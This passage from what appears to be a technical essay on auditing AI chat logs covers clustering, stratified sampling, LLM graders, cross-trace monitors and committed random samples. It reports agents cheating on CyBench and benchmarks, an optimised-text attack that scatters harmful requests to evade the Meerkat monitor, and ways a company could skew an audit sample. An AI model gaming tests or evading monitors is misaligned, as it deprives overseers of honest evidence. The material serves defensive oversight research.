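Lloyd's algorithm may not find that set, however. If it starts from 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, the chance that any of them is dangerous is 9.5%. If none is, the 100 dangerous transcripts will usually join an ordinary cluster, whose other members keep its centre from moving far towards them. A popular refinement, k-means++, is more likely to pick starting points far from those it has already chosen. With the distances in this example, it would raise the chance to roughly 20%.

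Running the algorithm several times and keeping the result with the smallest error may still miss the dangerous group. Giving that group its own centre leaves one fewer for the ordinary transcripts, so it reduces the total error by only 30 to 40 units out of about 300,000, or about 0.01%. Differences between runs elsewhere in the log could easily be larger.

K-means also fails when dangerous transcripts resemble ordinary ones. If the dangerous transcripts' average squared distance from an existing centre is already 0.35, giving them their own centre would reduce the k-means objective by only about 5 units. In the earlier example of 2,000 requests to unlock somebody else's phone, the chatbot helped in 100 cases, but all 2,000 summaries were identical. Their embeddings are therefore identical too, so k-means puts them in one cluster, and the cluster's single prototype has a 5% chance of being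 one of the 100. A random sample has a 9.5% chance of including at least one of the 100, because it would contain about two of the 2,000 requests on average.

An auditor who reads k-means prototypes is most likely to miss dangerous transcripts that are unlike all the others, including one another. Each of these is at the edge of a different cluster, and the prototypes are the transcripts nearest the centres.

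### Would a smaller bandwidth or more readings help?

A defender of matched subsets could reply that the kernel is too coarse. A smaller bandwidth ℓ would distinguish the dangerous transcripts more sharply from the rest, so the MMD should increase more when the subset omits them.

This is easy to check with a simplified log in which dangerous transcripts have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one another and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. The median heuristic then gives a bandwidth of about 1.26.

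| Bandwidth ℓ | MMD from omitting the dangerous group | Typical MMD of 1,000 random transcripts | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 0.000047 | 0.020 | 420 |
| 0.8 | 0.000059 | 0.027 | 460 |
| 0.45 | 0.000046 | 0.031 | 670 |
| 0.1 | 0.000010 | 0.032 | 3,200 |

Reducing the bandwidth from 1.26 to 0.8 slightly increases the penalty for omitting the dangerous transcripts, but it increases the background noise by a larger factor. Below 0.8, the dangerous transcripts no longer count as similar to one another, and the penalty falls too. No choice of bandwidth can help much, because the 1.4ε limit on the penalty applies at every bandwidth.

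A small bandwidth can help with selection if the 100 dangerous transcripts are near-copies, perhaps because someone's script sent the same request over and over. A very narrow kernel still treats near-copies as alike, while most other transcripts would resemble only themselves. Herding would therefore choose one of the near-copies early, unless larger groups of repeated requests filled all 1,000 places. A company that removed duplicates before matching would lose this benefit.

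A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would contain one dangerous transcript on average, and would include at least one 63% of the time. If the dangerous transcripts form a tight, isolated group, a matching method that spreads its picks evenly would include one almost every time. Random selection needs roughly 30,000 readings, three times as many, for a 95% chance. But matching's advantage here requires ten times as many readings as the auditor's budget allows, and it disappears if the dangerous transcripts are mixed in with ordinary ones.

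The MMD is a poor sign that a group is missing, even in a much larger subset. The auditor would have to draw about 98% of the log at random before the typical MMD fell to 0.00014, the most that the missing group could contribute to it.

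## How can an audit find rare failures and still report honest rates?

An auditor can sample suspicious transcripts at a much higher rate than ordinary ones and still get the prevalence right on average. For this to work, every logged transcript must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the auditor has to weight each sampled transcript by the number of logged transcripts it represents.

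Suppose 200 of the 1,000,000 transcripts in the invented log are harmful in a way the company can describe, so the true rate is 0.02%. An automatic flag marks 10,000 transcripts, including 160 of the 200 harmful ones. The auditor still has time to read 1,000 transcripts, and randomly draws 500 from the flagged transcripts and 500 from the other 990,000.

### Undoing the uneven rates

The flagged and unflagged transcripts are two strata. Each flagged transcript in the sample has a weight of 10,000/500 = 20, and each unflagged one has a weight of 990,000/500 = 1,980. To estimate how many harmful transcripts the log contains, the auditor adds up the weights of the harmful ones in the sample:

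Σᵢ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if transcript *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its chance of selection, so its weight is 1/πᵢ. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. A harmful flagged transcript has a 1 in 20 chance of selection and adds 20 to the sum when selected, so it adds 1 on average. A harmful unflagged transcript has a 1 in 1,980 chance and adds 1,980, so it also adds 1 on average. The 200 harmful transcripts therefore add 200 on average even if the flag is useless, though a bad flag makes the estimate less precise.

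The flagged stratum has a harm rate of 1.6%, so reading 500 transcripts from it should turn up eight harmful ones. The unflagged readings add 0.02 on average. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.2 on average, so the uneven sample should find about 40 times as many.

The precision of the rate improves much less. If stratum *h* holds a share *W*ₕ of the log, has a harm rate of *p*ₕ and gets *n*ₕ readings, the variance of the estimated rate is

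Σₕ *W*ₕ² *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

The standard error falls from 0.045 percentage points for the simple random sample to 0.029, which is still larger than the 0.02% rate the auditor is trying to measure. About 96% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged stratum, where 40 of the 990,000 transcripts are harmful and the auditor reads only 500.

Other ways of splitting the 1,000 readings give different results.

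| Flagged readings | Unflagged readings | Expected harmful transcripts found | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.2 | 0.044 |
| 166 | 834 | 2.7 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 500 | 8.0 | 0.029 |
| 900 | 100 | 14.4 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.0 | No valid estimate |

The top row keeps the log's proportions, as a matched subset would, and does barely better than simple random sampling even though the flag is closely related to the harm. The 166–834 split gives the most precise rate. Beyond that point, the auditor finds more failures but the rate becomes less precise, and with 900 flagged readings it is less precise than one from a simple random sample.

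### What the auditor can report

About 98% of audits with the even split would find no harmful transcripts in the unflagged stratum. If such an audit finds eight in the flagged stratum, its estimate is 8 × 20 = 160 harmful transcripts, or 0.016%. In the other 2% of audits, finding one harmful unflagged transcript adds 1,980 to the estimate, raising it to about 2,140. The estimate averages 200 over all possible samples, but about 70% of individual audits would report too few harmful transcripts.

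The usual margin of error hides this problem. Its formula uses the harm rate observed in each stratum, so a stratum where the audit finds no harm appears to have no variance. The auditor would calculate a standard error of about 0.006 points, a fifth of the true value.

Reporting the strata separately is safer. Eight of the 500 flagged transcripts read were harmful, which puts the number of harmful flagged transcripts between about 70 and 310, at 95% confidence. In the unflagged stratum, none of the 500 transcripts read was harmful, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, which allows up to 5,940 harmful transcripts. A simple random sample of 1,000 with no harmful transcripts would have put the upper limit for the whole log at about 3,000. Oversampling the flagged transcripts therefore gives the auditor eight real examples to study but a weaker upper limit on the total.

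We also learn very little about the flag from these readings. If it marks about 160 harmful transcripts and misses between 0 and 5,940, it could be catching anywhere from 3% to 100% of all harmful transcripts.

### Choosing the strata

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube chooses its sampling rates when it measures how often people watch videos that break its rules. When violations are rare, the best sampling rate for each group is roughly proportional to the square root of that group's violation rate. In the invented log, harm is about 400 times as common among flagged transcripts as among the rest, so the auditor should sample flagged transcripts at about 20 times the rate of the others, which gives the 166–834 split.

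The auditor has to estimate the harm rates first, usually from earlier samples. If no one has found a violation in a stratum, its estimated rate is zero and the formula assigns it no readings, so the audit would miss any harm that later appears there. People can also learn to evade a classifier by producing content that it scores as safe. Liu's remedy is to reserve 10% to 50% of the sample for draws at the ordinary rate. Reserving a fifth limits each weight to at most five times what it would be in a simple random sample.

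Clusters can also serve as strata. An auditor could rank 1,000 clusters by Clio's concern score, then put the ten highest-scoring clusters in one stratum and the rest in another. If those ten clusters held 10,000 transcripts, including 160 of the harmful ones, the arithmetic would be the same as for the flag.

Clusters have an advantage when nobody has named the failure, because no flag exists for it. Suppose k-means has put the 100 unnamed dangerous transcripts into a cluster of their own, one of 500 clusters. Drawing two transcripts at random from every cluster would then always include two of the dangerous ones. Each would have a weight of 50, so the estimate for that cluster would be exactly 100. The auditor needs at least two draws per cluster to estimate how much its transcripts differ and calculate a margin of error.

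With 10,000 small clusters, the guarantee no longer holds. An auditor who picks 1,000 of them at random and reads one transcript from each has a 10% chance of reaching the dangerous cluster, which is hardly better than a simple random sample. To do better, the auditor needs a reason to prefer certain clusters, such as a concern score, an odd topic or an unusual burst of activity.

A few strata are usually enough to measure a known harm. Liu reports textbook advice to stop at five to ten, and notes that each stratum should contain enough violations to estimate its rate. Merging two strata that have shown no violations can make the sample more informative, provided their sampling rates differ.

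### How online platforms do it

Social media companies have the same problem on a larger scale, and several have documented their solutions. They mostly measure prevalence as a share of views rather than posts. In *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook*, Facebook (2019) explains that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one.

YouTube reports a Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated proportion of views, excluding spam, that went to videos breaking the site's rules. Google commissioned Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes five sampling strata. Four are ranges of a classifier's risk score, and the fifth holds videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. Human reviewers judge the sampled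 videos. YouTube adjusts the number of reviews in each stratum daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days.

Barnett illustrates the method with a made-up population and 4,000 sampled views. The last column below follows from the other figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Expected violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
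| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.00% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.00% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The sample should contain about 24 violations, three times as many as a simple random sample of the same size. The standard error is 0.054 percentage points, about a quarter lower than the 0.071 for simple random sampling. In this invented audit, uneven sampling increases the number of violations found much more than it improves precision. Liu reports a similar pattern in real YouTube data, where uneven sampling more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

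YouTube gets a precise rate mainly by reviewing a large sample, thousands of views a day. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported a rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. Splitting the strata further would have helped little, since Barnett found that using nine strata lowered the standard error of the example only from 0.054 to 0.052. Barnett endorsed the method but had no access to YouTube's data or code, and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human review.

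By Liu's rule of thumb, a simple random sample must contain roughly 100 violations to estimate the true rate to within 20%. At the invented log's rate of 0.02%, an auditor would have to read about 500,000 transcripts, half of the log, to find that many.

Pinterest varies the sampling rate from item to item instead of using a few strata. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, with a small amount added to the score so that every item has some chance. Over a year of daily use, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

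Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens if sampling relies too heavily on the score. Using the unmodified score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score. At the fourth power, violations with low scores rarely enter the sample, and those that do have very large weights.

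A worse risk score did not bias the results. When Dobi and colleagues made the score worse at separating violations from acceptable content, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval became up to 63% wider. An auditor can therefore use the company's classifier to help choose the sample without having to trust it.

For its rarest categories, Meta publishes an upper limit instead of a range. According to its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), terrorist propaganda accounted for "at most 0.05%" of views on Facebook in late 2021. An auditor who finds no failures in the sample from the unflagged stratum could also report an upper limit. At Meta, at least two people label every sampled item, and a third decides if they disagree. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the calculation of the figures, but its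 opinion doesn't cover Meta's description of the method.

Changes in labelling can look like changes in behaviour. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. An auditor who compares two versions of a model should therefore have the same people label both samples, without telling them which version produced each transcript.

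### Grading the whole log

A company could skip sampling and have a language model grade every transcript. This is now affordable at the scale of the invented log, since Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. But even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly all of the transcripts are harmless.

Suppose the grader flags 90% of the harmful transcripts (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

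| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 4,999 | 994,801 | 999,800 |
| Total | 5,179 | 994,821 | 1,000,000 |

Only 180 of the 5,179 flags, about 3.5%, are correct. A company that used the share of transcripts flagged to estimate the rate of harm would report 0.52%, which is 26 times the true rate. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.018% for half of the flags to be correct.

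Sensitivity matters much less here, because perfect sensitivity would add only 20 true flags to the 5,179. Dobi and colleagues therefore design their instructions to the model mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the model still catches enough violations.

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

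With the figures above, this gives (0.5179% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.02%, which is the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the company believed the false positive rate was 0.48%, the corrected rate would be 0.042%, about twice the true rate. If it believed 0.52%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero.

A sample of 1,000 transcripts is too small to measure a false positive rate that precisely. A 0.5% rate measured on 1,000 harmless transcripts has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so the corrected prevalence would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. An auditor who ignored the grader and counted the harmful transcripts in a simple random sample of 1,000 would get a standard error about five times smaller.

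### Checking the grader on a random sample

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a grader's labels without having to know its error rates beforehand. The grader labels the whole log and people label a random sample. The estimate is

(share of the log that the grader flags) + (average of the human label minus the grader's label in the sample)

Both labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the grader flags too much, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate by the right amount on average. As with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a poor grader makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the human labels are correct.

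This works well for common behaviour. Suppose the system flatters the user in 5% of transcripts, and the grader has the same 90% sensitivity and 0.5% false positive rate. If people read 1,000 transcripts, the standard error is about 0.31 percentage points with the grader and 0.69 without it. The auditor would have to read almost 5,000 random transcripts to match that precision without a grader.

For the 200 harmful transcripts, the same method raises the standard error from 0.045 points to 0.22, because the random sample has to correct for false positives that are 25 times as common as the harm itself. A refined version multiplies the grader's labels by a factor chosen to minimise the error. The best factor here is about 0.035, so the grader's labels are nearly ignored, and the standard error is 0.044, only slightly below the original 0.045.

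The grader is much more useful for deciding what to read. If the auditor treats the flagged transcripts as a stratum and reads 500 of them and 500 unflagged ones, they can expect to find about 17 harmful transcripts, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.020 percentage points. Reading all 5,179 flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take about 430 hours and would eliminate sampling error in the flagged stratum. The 20 harmful transcripts that the grader missed would still be among the other 994,821.

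Another model could recheck the flags first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 162 harmful and 25 harmless transcripts would still be flagged, so 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because harmless transcripts that confuse one language model, such as violent fiction or a security exercise, often confuse another.

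People should check a random sample of the traffic the company wants to measure, because a set of clear textbook cases would make the grader look better than it is. Dobi and colleagues send people a random subsample of the items that the model labels each day, drawn with the same known selection probabilities, so the measured error rates apply to the published figure.

### Searching across transcripts

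A person planning a ransomware attack might use one conversation to ask for a script that encrypts files and another to ask for a web page demanding payment. A grader that reads one transcript at a time could mistake each request for ordinary work.

Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, built a system called Meerkat to find such combinations. Meerkat embeds the transcripts and sorts them into a hierarchy of clusters. An AI agent then receives the transcripts, the clusters and a plain-language description of what counts as a violation. The agent looks over the clusters, examines suspicious ones more closely and compares transcripts from different places. It then scores each transcript by how likely it is to be part of a violation and proposes groups of transcripts that together prove one.

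In one set of tests, Stein and colleagues hid six requests that together served a harmful project among about 100 times as many harmless ones. They scored each method's ranking of the transcripts by average precision, which is 1 if all the harmful transcripts come first and 0.01 or 0.02 for a random order. On biological misuse, Meerkat scored 0.142, while a monitor that judged each transcript separately scored close to zero. This is a real improvement, but a reader working down Meerkat's list would still have to read many harmless transcripts.

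Meerkat also improved detection of reward hacking, but by less, because a single transcript usually contains enough evidence. An agent without the clusters often failed on larger collections, so clustering seems to help even though nobody reads a prototype.

Meerkat has also been used on real agent runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents work at a computer's command line. In March 2026, the top entry had a success rate of 81.8%. Meerkat examined 364 of that entry's transcripts and found that the software around the model was giving it correct answers in hidden instruction files. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected runs with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place.

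They also searched 464 successful runs on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and found 16 (3.4%) in which the agent had cheated, about four times what earlier audits had estimated. People confirmed these cases by hand, so 16 is a sound minimum. It isn't an estimate of the total, because nobody knows how many cases the search missed, and the earlier audits show that a search can miss many.

A single search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. On a difficult case of distributed misuse, Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It ranked the harmful transcripts better than chance in one run at the lowest level and five at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. The largest collections in these tests held only about 600 transcripts, so an auditor with a million would have to narrow them down before using Meerkat.

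An attacker can exploit Meerkat's reliance on embeddings. Stein and colleagues added 250 tokens of text to each harmful request, optimised to scatter the requests across clusters. On ten cases, this cut Meerkat's average precision from 0.10 to 0.01. The attack required access to the embedding model, but it would threaten any method that selects transcripts by embedding, including kernel herding and k-means prototypes.

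Related systems search for patterns without looking for one particular violation. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to propose explanations for failures and test them across a collection of agent runs. Human experts who worked from its reports raised an agent system's performance by 30.4 percentage points over the unmodified version. This is good evidence that the reports help developers fix problems, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous runs *Insights Generator* misses.

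### Following unhappy users

OpenAI looked for failures without describing them in advance by searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models look for these conversations, work out whether ChatGPT had caused the change, and group the problems by theme. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without a warning or backup. The user's annoyed reply revealed a mistake that would have been hard to detect from the code alone.

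Violations of the Model Spec were only about twice as common in these conversations, so a worsening mood is a weak filter for rare harms. If it doubled the rate of the 200 harmful transcripts from 0.02% to 0.04%, 1,000 transcripts selected this way would include 0.4 of them on average instead of 0.2. The flag in the worked case, by comparison, raises the rate 80-fold. Sheahan doesn't report the baseline rate of violations, so we can't calculate their prevalence from the doubling.

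The search also detects failures only when users react badly to them. It would tend to miss the potentially belief-distorting conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, because users often rated those well. Its strength is that it can find many kinds of failure. The judges identified known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told which failures to expect, and more capable judges were better at detecting problems without raising false alarms.

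### Adding search results to a rate

An auditor can combine a search with a random sample by putting the confirmed harmful transcripts from the search in their own stratum. Each has a weight of 1 because it was certain to be included. The auditor then draws a random sample from all the other transcripts and weights it as usual. Suppose a search finds 50 of the 200 harmful transcripts and the auditor uses 50 readings to confirm them. The remaining 950 readings come from the other 999,950 transcripts. The estimated total is 50 plus the weighted count of harmful transcripts in the random sample, and it is correct on average.

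Its standard error is about 0.040 percentage points, compared with 0.045 for 1,000 random readings. Finding a quarter of the harm hardly improves the estimate of the rest. But the auditor now has 50 examples to study, and the company can use them to build a better flag for the next audit.

The auditor has to finish the search before drawing the random sample. If the auditor finds a harmful transcript in the random sample, searches for others like it and adds them with the same weight, the estimated rate will be far too high.

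### Estimating replies the log doesn't contain

A log records only one reply to most requests, but the model might answer differently on another try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a particular request. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is importance sampling, the same principle as reading more flagged transcripts and giving them smaller weights. Its estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

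The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not need an altered model. It generates many replies in stages and continues more of those that seem to be heading towards harm, adjusting the weights as it goes. Other methods search for rare inputs instead of rare replies. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest events and so estimates their rate as zero.

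None of these methods samples a deployment log, so they can't measure how often users encountered harm. Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors rarely have. A company could apply it to requests from its own log to find those that got a harmless reply but could easily have got a harmful one. When Angell and colleagues gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, its most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

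## What can a faithful sample of the logs still leave out?

A sample can represent only the log it comes from. If a company keeps some of its traffic out of the log, random samples, matched subsets and k-means prototypes will all miss that traffic, and the auditor won't be able to tell from the sample that anything is missing.

### Traffic outside the log

Tamkin and colleagues based their account of how people use Claude only on data from the consumer Free and Pro plans. They excluded business customers, including everyone who uses the API, which lets software send requests directly to the model. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some API traffic, but not traffic from certain trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data.

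Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, all Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They note that their rates best describe the conversations that remained.

Some exclusions are easy to overlook. In *Urania*, a Google Research system for summarising chat logs, one line of the summarising model's prompt is an instruction to ignore any conversation that is not in English.

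Dangerous use may well be more common in the excluded traffic. Someone planning a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, and the API is convenient for running thousands of automated requests. Agents can also do damage directly, but the main study by Williams and colleagues contains no Codex traffic. However, the spam network found with Clio was using the free version of Claude. This remains a plausible guess because nobody seems to have published a comparison of misuse rates in included and excluded traffic.

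Suppose the company in the invented example excludes a tenth of its 1,000,000 transcripts, and that tenth contains 60 of the 100 dangerous ones. The remaining log has 40 dangerous transcripts in 900,000, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 4.3% chance of including at least one, compared with 9.5% for the full log. A random sample of 1,000 from the excluded tenth would have a 45% chance.

If auditors know what share of the traffic the log excludes, they can at least work out how far a rate measured from the log could be from the true rate. Suppose the log covers 90% of the traffic and 1% of its transcripts are harmful. The excluded 10% could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so the true rate for all traffic is between 0.9% and 10.9%.

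A log can also omit part of a conversation. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and outsiders usually can't see all of it. OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they check for misbehaviour such as deception. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in their WildChat test, the average error for these kinds of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

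### Replies, conversations or accounts?

Even with a complete log, the results depend on what the auditor counts. Suppose a log covers ten users. Nine had one conversation each, with two replies, and the tenth had 11 conversations with 12 replies each. In case A, each of the tenth user's conversations contains one harmful reply, and the other users receive none. In case B, the tenth user receives no harmful replies, and the other nine receive one each.

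| Unit | Total in the log | Harmful in case A | Harmful in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 150 | 11 (7%) | 9 (6%) |
| Conversations | 20 | 11 (55%) | 9 (45%) |
| Accounts | 10 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) |

An auditor who samples replies or conversations would see little difference between the two cases, although the system harmed one person in the first and nine in the second. Sampling replies favours long conversations, and sampling conversations favours heavy users. A matched subset has the same bias as the unit it matches, so if each embedding stands for a conversation, the heavy user will fill about 55% of the subset.

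Accounts are the best of the three units for estimating how many people a model harms. Reading a whole account can also reveal harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing emotional dependence.

Sampling by reply can also cut transcripts short. When Clio samples replies, it discards everything after the latest sampled reply in each conversation, and deployment simulation stops at the sampled message too. An auditor reading these transcripts would miss any harm that came later in the conversation.

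To sample accounts, the auditor needs to know which conversations came from the same account. Williams and colleagues removed all identifiers linked to accounts before their analysis, which protects users but makes it impossible to calculate rates per account. A company could replace each account name with a random code, but a year of one person's conversations may well still identify them.

### Reading other people's conversations

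An auditor needs to read transcripts, but users expected their conversations to be confidential. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude check 5,000 conversations for information that could identify a person or a small group, and it found some in about 10%.

Summaries expose much less private information. In the same test, the rate fell to about 1.5% after Clio summarised each conversation, and the checker didn't find any in the final cluster descriptions. Summaries that quote users are riskier. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and planted fake secrets (email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings) in about 60% of them. K-means sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, and a program described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained a fake secret, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one.

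Clio's summaries are less exposed to this problem because they omit identifying details. But an audit report that quotes a prototype from each cluster would do what Mehta's program did.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used a filter to delete anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or a planted string. No secrets leaked, but this is weak evidence that real secrets would be safe, because the filter was designed to recognise the planted strings. It would miss a sentence that identifies someone by describing their job and home town.

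The defence also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Judging by the planted strings, the 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the conversations, so an auditor mapping the system's uses would lose much more than one measuring common behaviour.

*Urania* uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. For every possible result, it requires that

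Pr(result with the conversation) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a warning that would appear 1% of the time without a certain conversation can appear at most 2.7% of the time with it. But an auditor looking for a single catastrophic transcript wants a result that changes sharply when that transcript is present.

*Urania* achieves this by adding random noise at several steps. It finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters whose noisy sizes are too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. *Urania* then adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversations.

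*Urania* compared its topics with those found by a simplified version of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. It recovered 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest of four privacy settings, but only 8% and about 300 clusters at the strongest. The paper attributes the loss largely to the noisy k-means step, which puts many centres far from any conversation. It could not identify which topics had disappeared, but small ones are the most likely to have been lost.

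Even the strongest setting gave a fairly loose privacy guarantee. Its parts add up to an ε of 5, which allows one conversation to change the chance of a result by a factor of up to nearly 150. At the weakest setting the factor is about 24 million, so the formal guarantee offers little protection.

Other quality scores barely reflected the loss of topics. The average similarity between each private description and the nearest ordinary one was 0.75 at the weakest setting and 0.77 at the strongest. At the strongest setting, a language model preferred the private description to the ordinary one in 64% of comparisons. Both scores measure only the descriptions that *Urania* produced, so missing topics don't lower them.

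*Urania* also tested whether an observer could use the published descriptions to detect one sensitive conversation among 100. The observer scored 0.53 with *Urania* and 0.58 with the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs, chance could shift each score by about 0.04, so the test gives little evidence that the two differ.

The differential privacy guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so the limit on ε is 11 times as large for the heavy user with 11 conversations. For a group of 100 dangerous transcripts, it is 100 times as large, so differential privacy does not rule out finding the group, although the clustering and minimum sizes may still remove it.

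A less drastic compromise is to let a few auditors read a small number of transcripts under strict conditions. The company would keep the rest of the log private, but someone would have to decide which transcripts the auditors see.

### Who draws the sample?

A company that draws its own sample can improve the result without altering any transcripts. Suppose 1% of the log is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 contains 10 harmful transcripts on average. If the company draws 100 such samples, it is more likely than not to get at least one with three or fewer harmful transcripts. It could hand over that sample and truthfully describe how that sample was drawn.

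Kernel herding gives the company similar freedom, because each choice of embedding model and bandwidth can produce a different subset. Fixing these settings in advance prevents the company from trying several and picking the subset it likes best. But herding is deterministic, so a company that knows the settings can work out exactly which 1,000 transcripts the auditor will read. It could then remove the embarrassing ones from the log and run herding again.

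A small MMD doesn't prove that nothing was removed, because it is computed between the subset and whatever log the company supplies. Even if the subset were compared with the full log, omitting all 100 dangerous transcripts would raise the MMD by at most 0.00014.

Election officials have a good solution to the selection problem. In a risk-limiting audit, people inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or have counted every ballot. Officials first prepare a manifest, a list of where all the ballots are stored. In Colorado, they then roll ten-sided dice in public to create a seed, a number that a published program uses to choose which ballots to inspect. This makes the selection impossible to predict and lets anyone check it afterwards.

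*OVIG* (2026) applies the same idea to checks on how a company trained an AI model. The company must first commit to its evidence. The protocol then generates a seed from that evidence and a public random number that did not exist when the company committed.

An audit of the invented log could work as follows:

1. The company computes a hash of each transcript, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. It mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can guess a short transcript from its hash.
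2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. It publishes that hash.
3. The auditor waits for a public random number and uses it to select 1,000 positions on the list.
4. The company hands over those transcripts and proves that each one was on the list.

Each proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million transcripts. *Right to History* (2026) proposes such a structure for recording agents' actions and cites earlier work in which 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for a log of 80 million events. *Mandato* (2026) uses hashes in a similar way, so an operator can disclose sensitive details later without storing personal data in bulk in the audit trail.

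The auditor can use the seed for stratified sampling too, but the company must commit to each transcript's stratum beforehand. Otherwise it could move an embarrassing transcript into a stratum that the auditor samples at a low rate.

### Was the list complete?

A random sample from a fixed list can't include transcripts that the company left off the list. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that financial auditing standards distinguish occurrence (every recorded event happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). An auditor can test occurrence by picking entries from a company's sales ledger and looking for evidence of each sale. To test completeness, the auditor starts from a different record, such as the warehouse's list of deliveries, and checks that each one appears in the ledger.

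Zhao applies this to a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor can't verify this from the agent's own log, because the agent might send an email without recording it. The auditor should compare that log with the mail gateway's record of deliveries, which the agent does not write, and with the authorisation server's record of approvals.

Some designs link each log entry to the previous one by a hash, so that anyone can detect later changes. According to *Mandato*, this kind of log and its public checkpoints let an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao disagrees, because the links protect only entries that the system wrote. Zhao is right about any action that can bypass the logging system.

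For a chatbot, an auditor could compare the log with billing or network records kept by a different team. If both totals were exact, a gap of 100 transcripts would be obvious. But users delete conversations and some contracts forbid storage, so the totals won't agree and the company has to explain the difference. Checking 1,000 billing records against the log one by one would have a 9.5% chance of finding any of the 100 missing transcripts.

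### What the law requires

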